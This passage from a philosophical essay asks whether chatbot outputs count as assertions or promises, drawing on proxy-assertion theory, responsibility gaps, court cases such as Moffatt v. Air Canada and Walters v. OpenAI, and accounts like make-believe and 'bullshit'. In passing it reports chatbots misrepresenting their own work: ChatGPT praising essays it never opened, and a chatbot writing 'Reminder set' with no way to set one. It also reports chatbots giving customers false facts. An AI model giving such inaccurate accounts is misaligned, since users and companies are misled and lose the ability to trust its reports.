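Arora defends a broader version of the view. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) cites him, among others, for the idea that a machine's outputs may be proxy assertions when people suitably authorise or adopt them. These people might be the machine's designers, the company that deploys it, or both. The machine then doesn't have to resemble RobotCop, so an ordinary shop's chatbot could qualify.

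### Loudspeakers and press secretaries

The principal is harder to identify when the chatbot is general-purpose. One user may ask it about the First World War, a rash, and whether to leave her husband. The developer probably has no view about her marriage, and may well tell users to check important answers. The user isn't the principal either, although she can become the speaker by copying the chatbot's draft into an email and sending it. Williams and Bayne considered using proxy assertion to make sense of chatbots and found this approach unsatisfactory.

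Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, but this doesn't make the systems asserters. If a shop's chatbot is like a loudspeaker carrying a manager's announcement, only the shop makes an assertion. A press secretary, however, can make claims of her own. Journalists remember whether her statements held up, and she can resign if told to lie. To make assertions as she does, the chatbot has to meet the same conditions, including being subject to sanction by others.

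The dilemma seems to be a sound objection to the view that being a proxy makes a chatbot an asserter. One might look for a middle option because a chatbot, unlike a loudspeaker, composes sentences that nobody at the shop has read. But a speechwriter composes a minister's speech, and the minister still makes the claims in it. The objection doesn't show that the shop has asserted nothing. A company can be answerable for a sentence that none of its staff has considered, just as someone who hands over a signed blank cheque may have to pay a sum he never chose.

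*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. It also warns against holding individuals responsible for claims they haven't made. For example, an engineer who once worked on a model's training hasn't told any customer that her parcel has shipped.

### The assistant that is still learning

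The philosopher Guido Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple purchases but thinks it fails for more sophisticated assistants. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, he imagines "Alexa 2.0", which controls a household's devices, keeps its owner company and adapts to her. If she orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because she was dealing with Amazon through the device. But suppose she tells the assistant to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon warned her in the manual that the assistant might need a year to adapt to her, and a technician finds nothing wrong with it. Löhr thinks Amazon would be responsible if the assistant were defective, but that it isn't defective, because it is supposed to learn from its mistakes. Or suppose the assistant promises to buy her a new product as soon as it comes out, and doesn't. Amazon can check that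 the program is working properly, but can't tell her why the assistant failed.

Philosophers have discussed responsibility gaps since Andreas Matthias described them in 2004. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control this. Critics reply that such cases may be accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find anyone responsible.

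Löhr thinks that this reply doesn't work for speech. We can't describe a conversation without saying that someone claimed or promised something, and these words normally imply that someone is answerable for it. That responsibility is also owed to someone, in this case the assistant's owner. If neither Amazon nor the assistant can be answerable to the owner, Löhr sees two options. We can deny that the assistant said or promised anything, which he thinks would leave us with no way to describe what it does, or we can broaden our notion of responsibility to cover the assistant. He finds the second option more attractive.

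His examples don't clearly show that Amazon isn't responsible. If a shop gives a new clerk a "trainee" badge, customers may be more patient with him, but the shop still has to fix the mistake when he sells someone the wrong item. A speaker can also be responsible for things outside its control. An insurer can't prevent storms, but it must pay what it promised when one damages a roof. The assistant's unpredictability may show that Amazon isn't to blame for the cold food, but whether Amazon made a commitment about the oven would still depend on what it told its customers to expect.

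Löhr could reply that the trainee owes the customer an apology too, and that when the speaker is a machine, there is no trainee to give one. This reply is more convincing for a companion that someone talks to every day. In one of Löhr's dialogues, the assistant gives a user in Amsterdam the time of a film in Hong Kong, then promises to be more careful. If it makes the same mistake the next week, a letter of apology from Amazon would be an odd response. But broadening the notion of responsibility wouldn't obviously help the user. He could then call the assistant responsible, but if it has no interests, his complaint would still make no difference to it.

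Denying that the assistant promises anything also seems less drastic than Löhr suggests. Drivers who say the satnav "told" them to turn left don't think it owed them the truth, and other people understand what they mean.

### A bereavement fare and two doctors

Nickel foresaw that a company might disown what its machine had said. In his example, an airline's ticketing system misses a price rise, and the airline then claims that the resulting agreements aren't binding because they don't reflect its intentions. Eleven years later, a real airline tried a similar defence.

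After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline didn't accept applications after travel. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

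In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

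The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. It therefore did not have to decide whether the chatbot, or even the airline, had promised a reduced fare. It also made the airline pay for a statement that went beyond the airline's policies, a kind of case that Green and Michel's argument does not settle.

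A German court reached a similar result in 2026. Aesthetify GmbH, the company of two doctors who appear on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, had a chatbot on its website. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes and offered an appointment, according to a court document from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued the company. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the doctors hold no specialist qualifications. The company adjusted the chatbot and admitted that the statements were wrong, but refused to sign a declaration that it would not repeat them.

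The Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the false claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and ZWP online adds that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial acts. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not yet final because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

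DLA Piper takes the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. Legislators may also rule out the third-party defence. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

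### Contracts that nobody read

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form contracts, but the parties are the people or companies using them. So although people make contracts by exchanging promises, a program's ability to form a contract doesn't by itself show that it can promise. Section 14 allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. The official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no volition of its own. It also recognizes that programs might one day act autonomously, and leaves it to the courts to interpret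 the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. If Alexa 2.0 buys something on its owner's behalf, that person may well be the owner rather than Amazon, so she could have to pay for something she didn't want.

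Under the Model Law, the other party also can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot into selling her a television for one euro probably couldn't hold the shop to the sale. A passenger who unknowingly paid the old fare in Nickel's example would have a much better case. Her case depends on what she and the airline could expect of each other, whether or not the program understood what it was selling.

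### What a reader may take for fact

In defamation law, it matters whether a reasonable reader would understand the words as stating a fact. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the plaintiff was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had no part in the case, sued OpenAI.

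A Georgia trial court ruled for the company in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, OpenAI warned users that it made mistakes, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages, so it could have ruled against him even if a reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact.

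The German chatbot also produced a false statement about real people, but potential patients could reasonably expect a medical practice to know its own doctors' qualifications. The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings don't conflict, but they suggest that much depends on where people read a chatbot's statements and what the company has told them about the chatbot.

None of this settles whether ChatGPT accused Walters of anything. Suppose a customer hears a parrot through a closed door and reasonably thinks a clerk has promised to message her. If the shop knows about her mistake and does nothing, it may have to compensate her for her loss, although nobody made her a promise. Nor does the fact that courts hold companies responsible for machines' outputs show that machines don't assert anything. When a clerk lies to a customer, he has made an assertion, even though his employer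 may have to pay for the lie.

### Verdicts that people can challenge

Riehl could find out that ChatGPT was wrong, but many people who ask a chatbot about a public figure will not check. Jülich cites an experiment in which providing sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. He points out that journalists and experts can be held to account after they speak, whereas a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly accountable for it. He therefore wants the grounds for the verdict to be available from the start.

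Jülich proposes that in high-stakes matters, such as those affecting people's health, liberty or political decisions, a machine should assert or deny something only if it can present a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". He adapts this from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that we may not even assert that the digit 7 either occurs infinitely often in pi or doesn't, until someone has a way to establish which.

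In Jülich's main example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he awarded oil leases. The standard that the chatbot applies requires that he gave a company favourable terms, that he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and that he gave the one in exchange for the other. For the value of the benefit, suppose that the certified lower and upper bounds are ℓ and u, and that the threshold is τ. The rule is then:

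- If ℓ ≥ τ, the benefit meets the threshold.
- If u < τ, it doesn't.
- In all other cases, the matter is undetermined.

At first, the available records put the value between $300,000 and $800,000, and no official finding links the payments to the leases, so the chatbot has to answer "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee finds that the payments bought favourable terms, and better records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may now assert that the secretary's conduct meets the standard. To deny it, the chatbot would need grounds that exclude every way of meeting the standard, since failing to find a bribe doesn't show there wasn't one. If it has adequate certificates for both the assertion and the denial, it must again answer "Undetermined".

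Jülich also proves that if a system always answers yes or no and backs every answer with a sound certificate, we could decide any case within its scope by running the system and looking up the certificate. Where no such method is available, a system that never answers "Undetermined" has to give some verdicts without adequate grounds, treat missing evidence as a reason to deny, or exclude the hard cases from its scope. A low rate of "Undetermined" answers could therefore mean either that the operator has found better records or that it has stopped accepting difficult questions.

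Jülich recognises that the proposal has practical problems. A benefits office may face a legal deadline for deciding a claim that the system leaves undetermined. A politician may look guilty if a chatbot keeps answering "Undetermined", even if it does so only because a general denial is hard to certify. Jülich suggests also assessing specific allegations, such as whether the politician took a particular payment, because these are easier to refute. The system must also identify the claims it is making, which is difficult in free-flowing conversation, and the check might miss an insinuation.

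Jülich takes no position on whether language models can assert. He distinguishes having grounds for a verdict from accepting responsibility for it, because either can exist without the other. A shop could adopt a modest version of his proposal by attaching the warehouse scan to its message about a parcel. The customer might then notice that the label number wasn't hers, but she would still have to complain to the shop. In the corruption case, a citizen accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. She can see from the certificate how the chatbot applied that figure, but the institution that chose it has to defend it.

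## If chatbot outputs are not full assertions, what are they?

When a shop's chatbot writes that a parcel has left the warehouse, the customer usually learns where her parcel is. If she points out that the label number isn't hers, the chatbot may check again and retract the message. But if the message was wrong, it is hard to find anyone who vouched for it, since nobody at the shop read it and the chatbot may have nothing to lose. It is therefore puzzling how chatbots could assert things exactly as people do, yet people learn too much from their outputs for them to be easily dismissed as noise. Philosophers have offered at least four solutions to this puzzle.

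### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, because most theories of meaning require intentions, conventions or causal connections that chatbots lack. He thinks people can still learn from chatbots, without being deluded, because they treat the outputs as props in a game of make-believe, an idea he takes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. A prop is a real thing whose features determine what the players should imagine. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, even though no one grew the banana for that purpose. Similarly, when a customer reads a chatbot's message about her parcel, she should imagine that an assistant has told her about it.

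Make-believe can teach people about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where a real town is. The customer likewise plays along to find out about her parcel. Whether she gains knowledge depends on how reliably the software produces its props, so a chatbot can be worth consulting even though a Ouija board isn't.

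Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He concluded that the program could cause "delusional thinking" in normal people. Mallory doubts this. If the secretary had believed that she was talking to a new kind of mind, she might have worried about switching it off at night. She may have just wanted privacy, like a theatregoer who doesn't want a colleague to see her cry over a character.

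But a customer might be neither deluded nor pretending. She may read the chatbot's message as she would a departure board, without imagining that anyone is speaking to her. Mallory would probably call this make-believe too. He thinks even using a pocket calculator requires make-believe, because it produces mere marks that we treat as answers to our questions.

Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators, when chatbots really are more like human speakers, not just more convincing. Mallory replies by comparing chatbots to characters in computer games, which have become far more expressive since Pac-Man without becoming any more real. The reply is fair as far as it goes, since a simulation can improve greatly without becoming the thing it simulates.

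For some activities, though, a good enough imitation is the real thing. If guests pretend that a kitchen robot is a chef and it serves them an edible dinner, it has cooked, but two actors who go through a wedding on stage are not married. A chatbot that looks up a tracking record, cites it as a reason and withdraws its message when the record changes has actually done much of what the customer is supposed to imagine. Taking on an obligation seems more like getting married, so the make-believe account is more convincing for a promise such as "I'll message you" than for a statement such as "Your parcel left this morning".

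### What is a language model a model of?

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. He argues that a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, rather than the world. On this view, a chatbot's reply is an imaginary text of that class, roughly what a helpful assistant would write in such a conversation. He thinks people who take the reply as a description of the world are misusing the model, as if they were using a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels.

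One of Ruyant's reasons is that models process fragments of words. Some split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a fragment of a thing. But the letter "p" doesn't stand for part of a parcel either, and written English can still describe parcels. Another is that developers train these models on text and not on direct data about the world. Reynolds points out that Ruyant limits his conclusion to systems trained this way.

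Ruyant's own theory may also count against his view here. He holds that what a model represents depends on norms for using it appropriately, which its makers or an institution can set. If a developer trains a model to answer from records, and a shop deploys it to tell customers where their parcels are, then using it to find a parcel seems appropriate.

He is more persuasive on how an imaginary text becomes a real one. Engineers use a model to imagine a bridge, and the bridge is a fiction until someone builds it. In the same way, a chatbot's draft email is a fiction until someone sends it, and whoever sends it is responsible for it. This would explain why nobody seems to stand behind a chatbot's answer, because nobody has adopted it yet. The account is harder to apply to a shop's automatic replies, because no one chooses to send each reply, though the shop has arguably adopted them all in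 advance by switching the system on.

Ruyant objects to deployments that encourage people to treat a model as an agent. He would rather companies presented an openly fictional character. Patients might well refuse to consult a fictional human doctor, and he thinks they would be right to. In his view, an "AI doctor" is just as fictional, but the fiction is harder to notice.

### Indifference to the truth

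In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater called the outputs of systems like ChatGPT bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, true or not. The term fits ChatGPT's praise for Amanda Guinzburg's essays well, since it had not opened them. It also fits a chatbot that writes "Reminder set" when it has no way of setting one.

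However, only a speaker can bullshit, it seems. A stopped clock shows the same time whether or not it is correct, but it isn't bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter could care about the truth but has other priorities, like a salesman who wants to close a deal. If a chatbot can't care about anything, it can't be indifferent to the truth in this sense.

We could instead call the text bullshit, as people do with a press release without knowing who wrote it. But a press release deserves the name because somebody wrote it without regard for the truth. With a chatbot, the careless party might be a shop that installs it without checking how often it is wrong. On this reading, nobody vouches for the chatbot's claims because the people who could have didn't bother. That may be a fair criticism of the shop, but it leaves open what kind of act, if any, the chatbot performs.

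Current systems are also probably not indifferent to truth. Ruyant largely agrees with the bullshit account, because he thinks that tracking the truth is not among a language model's functions. But Reynolds points out that not all training rewards what raters approve of. If the developer rewards code that passes its tests, or proofs that a checker accepts, a wrong answer counts against the model even if someone would have liked it. A model trained this way does not seem indifferent to truth, at least in code and proofs. Researchers have also changed what a model wrote by shifting its internal representation of truth, which is further evidence against complete indifference.

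Training of this kind doesn't keep a model informed, though. Reynolds thinks the trouble is often that the facts have no way to affect the answer, rather than that the model has a bad attitude to them. He proposes an experiment with medical questions, some of which doctors can answer from published guidelines and some of which require a new measurement of the patient. If lack of access is the problem, the guidelines should help mainly with the first kind of question and a measuring tool mainly with the second, whereas a bullshitter might ignore both the guidelines and the tool. If a system reliably answers correctly once it can find out the facts, it makes more sense to improve its access to them than to complain that it doesn't care about them.

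### Toddlers and half-promises

Williams and Bayne think that chatbot outputs are borderline cases of assertion. They observe that few abilities have sharp boundaries. A child who can take a few hesitant steps is not yet clearly able to walk, but it would be misleading to say that she can't walk at all. Similarly, they think that a toddler who answers "Zoo!" makes a proto-assertion, which has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part.

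A toddler may reliably say "dino!" when she sees a picture of a dinosaur and still be very confused about what a dinosaur is. She can learn when her mother corrects her ("That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros"), but Williams and Bayne say there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for her. She therefore seems to fail the same part of Butlin and Viebahn's test for assertion as chatbots do. Yet few people would conclude that her words are no more like an assertion than a thermometer reading is.

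Chatbots have a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses from toddlers. They may understand many words better than a toddler does, even if they learned them only from text. Someone blind from birth can understand a good deal about red from what people say about it, and Williams and Bayne think a chatbot's understanding could be partial in the same way. Belief may also come in degrees, since philosophers disagree about whether animals have full beliefs and whether delusions are beliefs. Chatbots also largely conform to the norms of assertion and can respond to correction. Williams and Bayne conclude that the usual objections show that chatbots have the features of assertion only in part. They think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion than chatbots are.

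Green and Michel object to Nickel that nobody can promise to a degree. They say the same of asserting, so the objection applies here too. Williams and Bayne reply that it is more natural to think children acquire these abilities bit by bit than all at once. Both sides could be right, because a person can have part of an ability even if the act is all or nothing. A child learning chess may be only half able to play, but in any given game she has either castled or not. So Williams and Bayne can hold that the *ability* to assert comes in degrees without calling "Zoo!" half an assertion. It may just be unclear whether "Zoo!" is an assertion.

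Their argument is about assertion, and it is less clear that there could be proto-promises. Suppose a four-year-old borrows a friend's toy and says, "I promise I'll give it back tomorrow." She knows she is supposed to return it but may not be sure when tomorrow is. Adults often treat such promises as practice. They remind her of what she said, and if she won't give the toy back, her father does. But her partial grasp of promising can't create a partial obligation to return the toy.

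Perhaps an obligation can also be partial by giving someone only some of the rights that a promise normally does, such as the rights to have the thing done, to be told if it can't be done, and to get an explanation or amends if it isn't. The law already allows lopsided arrangements. In many places, an adult who makes a contract with a minor has to honour it, while the minor can usually back out. A chatbot's "I'll message you" might then be a proto-promise if the customer could expect the system to warn her of a problem and explain what went wrong, but couldn't demand the message itself.

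An AI agent with memory could do both of these things, but being able to warn the customer is different from *owing* her a warning. If a chatbot can't owe anyone a message, it isn't obvious how it could owe anyone a warning. Dividing the promise into smaller rights raises the same question about each one. We can tolerate an unclear answer for the four-year-old because her father takes over when necessary and she will soon stop needing him to, whereas the shop would have to take over for the chatbot indefinitely.

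### Changing the concept of assertion

Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories of assertion are too centred on humans. If so, we may need a new, more abstract concept of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* they imagine that a program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask what would make it true that the program *takes a stand* on whether she is a high risk, rather than merely representing her as one. They propose looking for a concept on which assertions give their audience as much knowledge as possible, which makes them somewhat sympathetic to Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows.

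Neither of them thinks he needs such a concept himself, however. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category at all. Dever is drawn to the view that anyone who predicates something of an object, for example by describing Lucie as a high risk, has thereby committed themselves to it.

Williams and Bayne want any new theory to beat the existing ones by standards that both sides accept. Other revised concepts have met this requirement. For example, zoologists who stopped classifying whales as fish could show that the new classification explained more about whales. A concept of assertion based on knowledge would likewise easily explain why people learn from chatbots.

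But people can learn things from sources that assert nothing. In Mallory's example, someone watches the film *Fargo* and comes to believe, correctly, that Fargo is in North Dakota. Mallory thinks that whether the viewer gains knowledge is a separate question from what, if anything, the film has said. He takes this as a reason not to interpret chatbots in whatever way gives us the most knowledge. A concept that left out answerability would also be of little use to a customer with a complaint. The revised concept could therefore be better for studying how people learn but worse for deciding who owes them an explanation, and it is hard to see which of these purposes both sides would agree to put first.

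The table sets out how each account could explain the facts about the parcel message.

| Account | Why people learn from it | Why they can correct it | Why nobody seems to stand behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-believe | The software reliably produces props that match the facts | A correction changes what the players should imagine | A fictional assistant can't answer for anything, though a person can adopt its words |
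| Bullshit | Plausible sentences are often true | A correction changes what will sound plausible | The chatbot, or the company behind it, doesn't care about the truth |
| Proto-assertion | The chatbot has partial understanding and states that resemble beliefs | It can respond to reasons, at least to some extent | Others can penalise it only in a limited sense |
| A revised concept of assertion | Assertion is whatever best gives its audience knowledge | A false claim breaks the new norm | Being answerable may not be part of the concept |

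The accounts differ most in how they explain correction. If a chatbot just apologises and changes its answer whenever someone complains, the bullshit account explains this at least as well as the others. But if it rechecks the record and refuses to change a correct answer, it is responding to something other than the customer's approval. Proto-assertion then seems the most natural description, although a defender of the make-believe account can say that the software has become a better prop. None of the accounts makes the chatbot answerable to the customer, so what she can reasonably do with its message depends partly on how she can protect herself if it is wrong.

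### Relying on a machine and trusting a speaker

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that most people treat chatbots as informants, for instance by arguing with them and accepting "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. The philosopher Miranda Fricker takes from Edward Craig the distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. A thermometer is a mere source of information, which we rely on and judge only by its accuracy. A friend who tells us that it's cold outside is an informant, whom we trust and can also challenge, correct and accuse of being evasive.

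Petruzella thinks people abandon this attitude when a chatbot talks about its own inner life. They consider whether it is right when it says that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but if it says that it finds a problem interesting, they reply that it is "just saying that". They may also believe one chatbot's denial that it has feelings but dismiss another's claim to have them as a product of its training, although training shaped both answers. Petruzella argues that people should examine such claims and not reject them in advance. He doesn't argue that chatbots have feelings, or even that their claims to have them are likely to be true.

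One objection is that the model learned about Hastings from scholars who had evidence for what they wrote, but it can't learn about its own states from what humans write about feelings. Petruzella answers that we accept other people's reports of pain without tracing where their knowledge came from. He adds that we trust a chatbot about history mainly because we can check what it says.

Petruzella is right that it is unfair to accept denials and dismiss claims without examining either. But a person can consistently trust a source on one subject and not on another, as when someone relies on a thermometer for the temperature and ignores what it seems to show about the humidity. The customer can likewise rely on a chatbot about her parcel, since she can check its answer against the tracking record, and suspend judgement about whether it enjoys helping her. She would be unreasonable only if no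 evidence could change her mind, and Petruzella's more serious complaint is that people treat these questions that way.

Petruzella also says that if people are only pretending to receive testimony from chatbots, we should ask why they keep doing it. Mallory's answer is that people learn things by pretending. On his account, a customer who argues with a chatbot may just be finding out how reliable it is.

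A promise to message the customer involves claims about the system itself, some of which are about how it operates rather than its inner life. Petruzella separates reports about a system's operation and limits from reports about its preferences, feelings and conscious experience, and notes that people already take the first kind seriously. "I've set up an alert" is a report of the first kind, because the shop can check it in the system's logs. "I really want to keep you informed" is much harder to check, but the customer can plan her afternoon without believing it.

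One drawback of treating the message as an instrument reading is that the customer can't refer her sister to the chatbot as she could to a clerk. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have proposed an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony", which Williams and Bayne describe. A machine produces quasi-testimony if people designed its output to resemble testimony and conform to a norm like those for testimony. Examples include station announcements and the dates printed on photographs. People can then expect the machine to be right because it is *supposed* to be, and not just because it usually has been. This explains why a false message might make the customer feel wronged and not merely unlucky. But the designers and the shop were supposed to make sure that the message was right, so the expectation gives her a complaint against them and not obviously against the chatbot.

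Some philosophers think people and instruments differ less than this suggests. According to Mallory, Ernest Sosa proposes that learning from testimony is a kind of learning from instruments. On that view, a customer who believes a careful clerk is also relying on a well-calibrated source. Either way, she has to judge what the source is reliable for. Reynolds expects training on text to preserve general patterns better than particulars such as exact quotations, identifiers and who said what. If he is right, the customer can rely on a chatbot with no access to records for a rough idea of how customs clearance works, but should ignore any tracking number it gives her.
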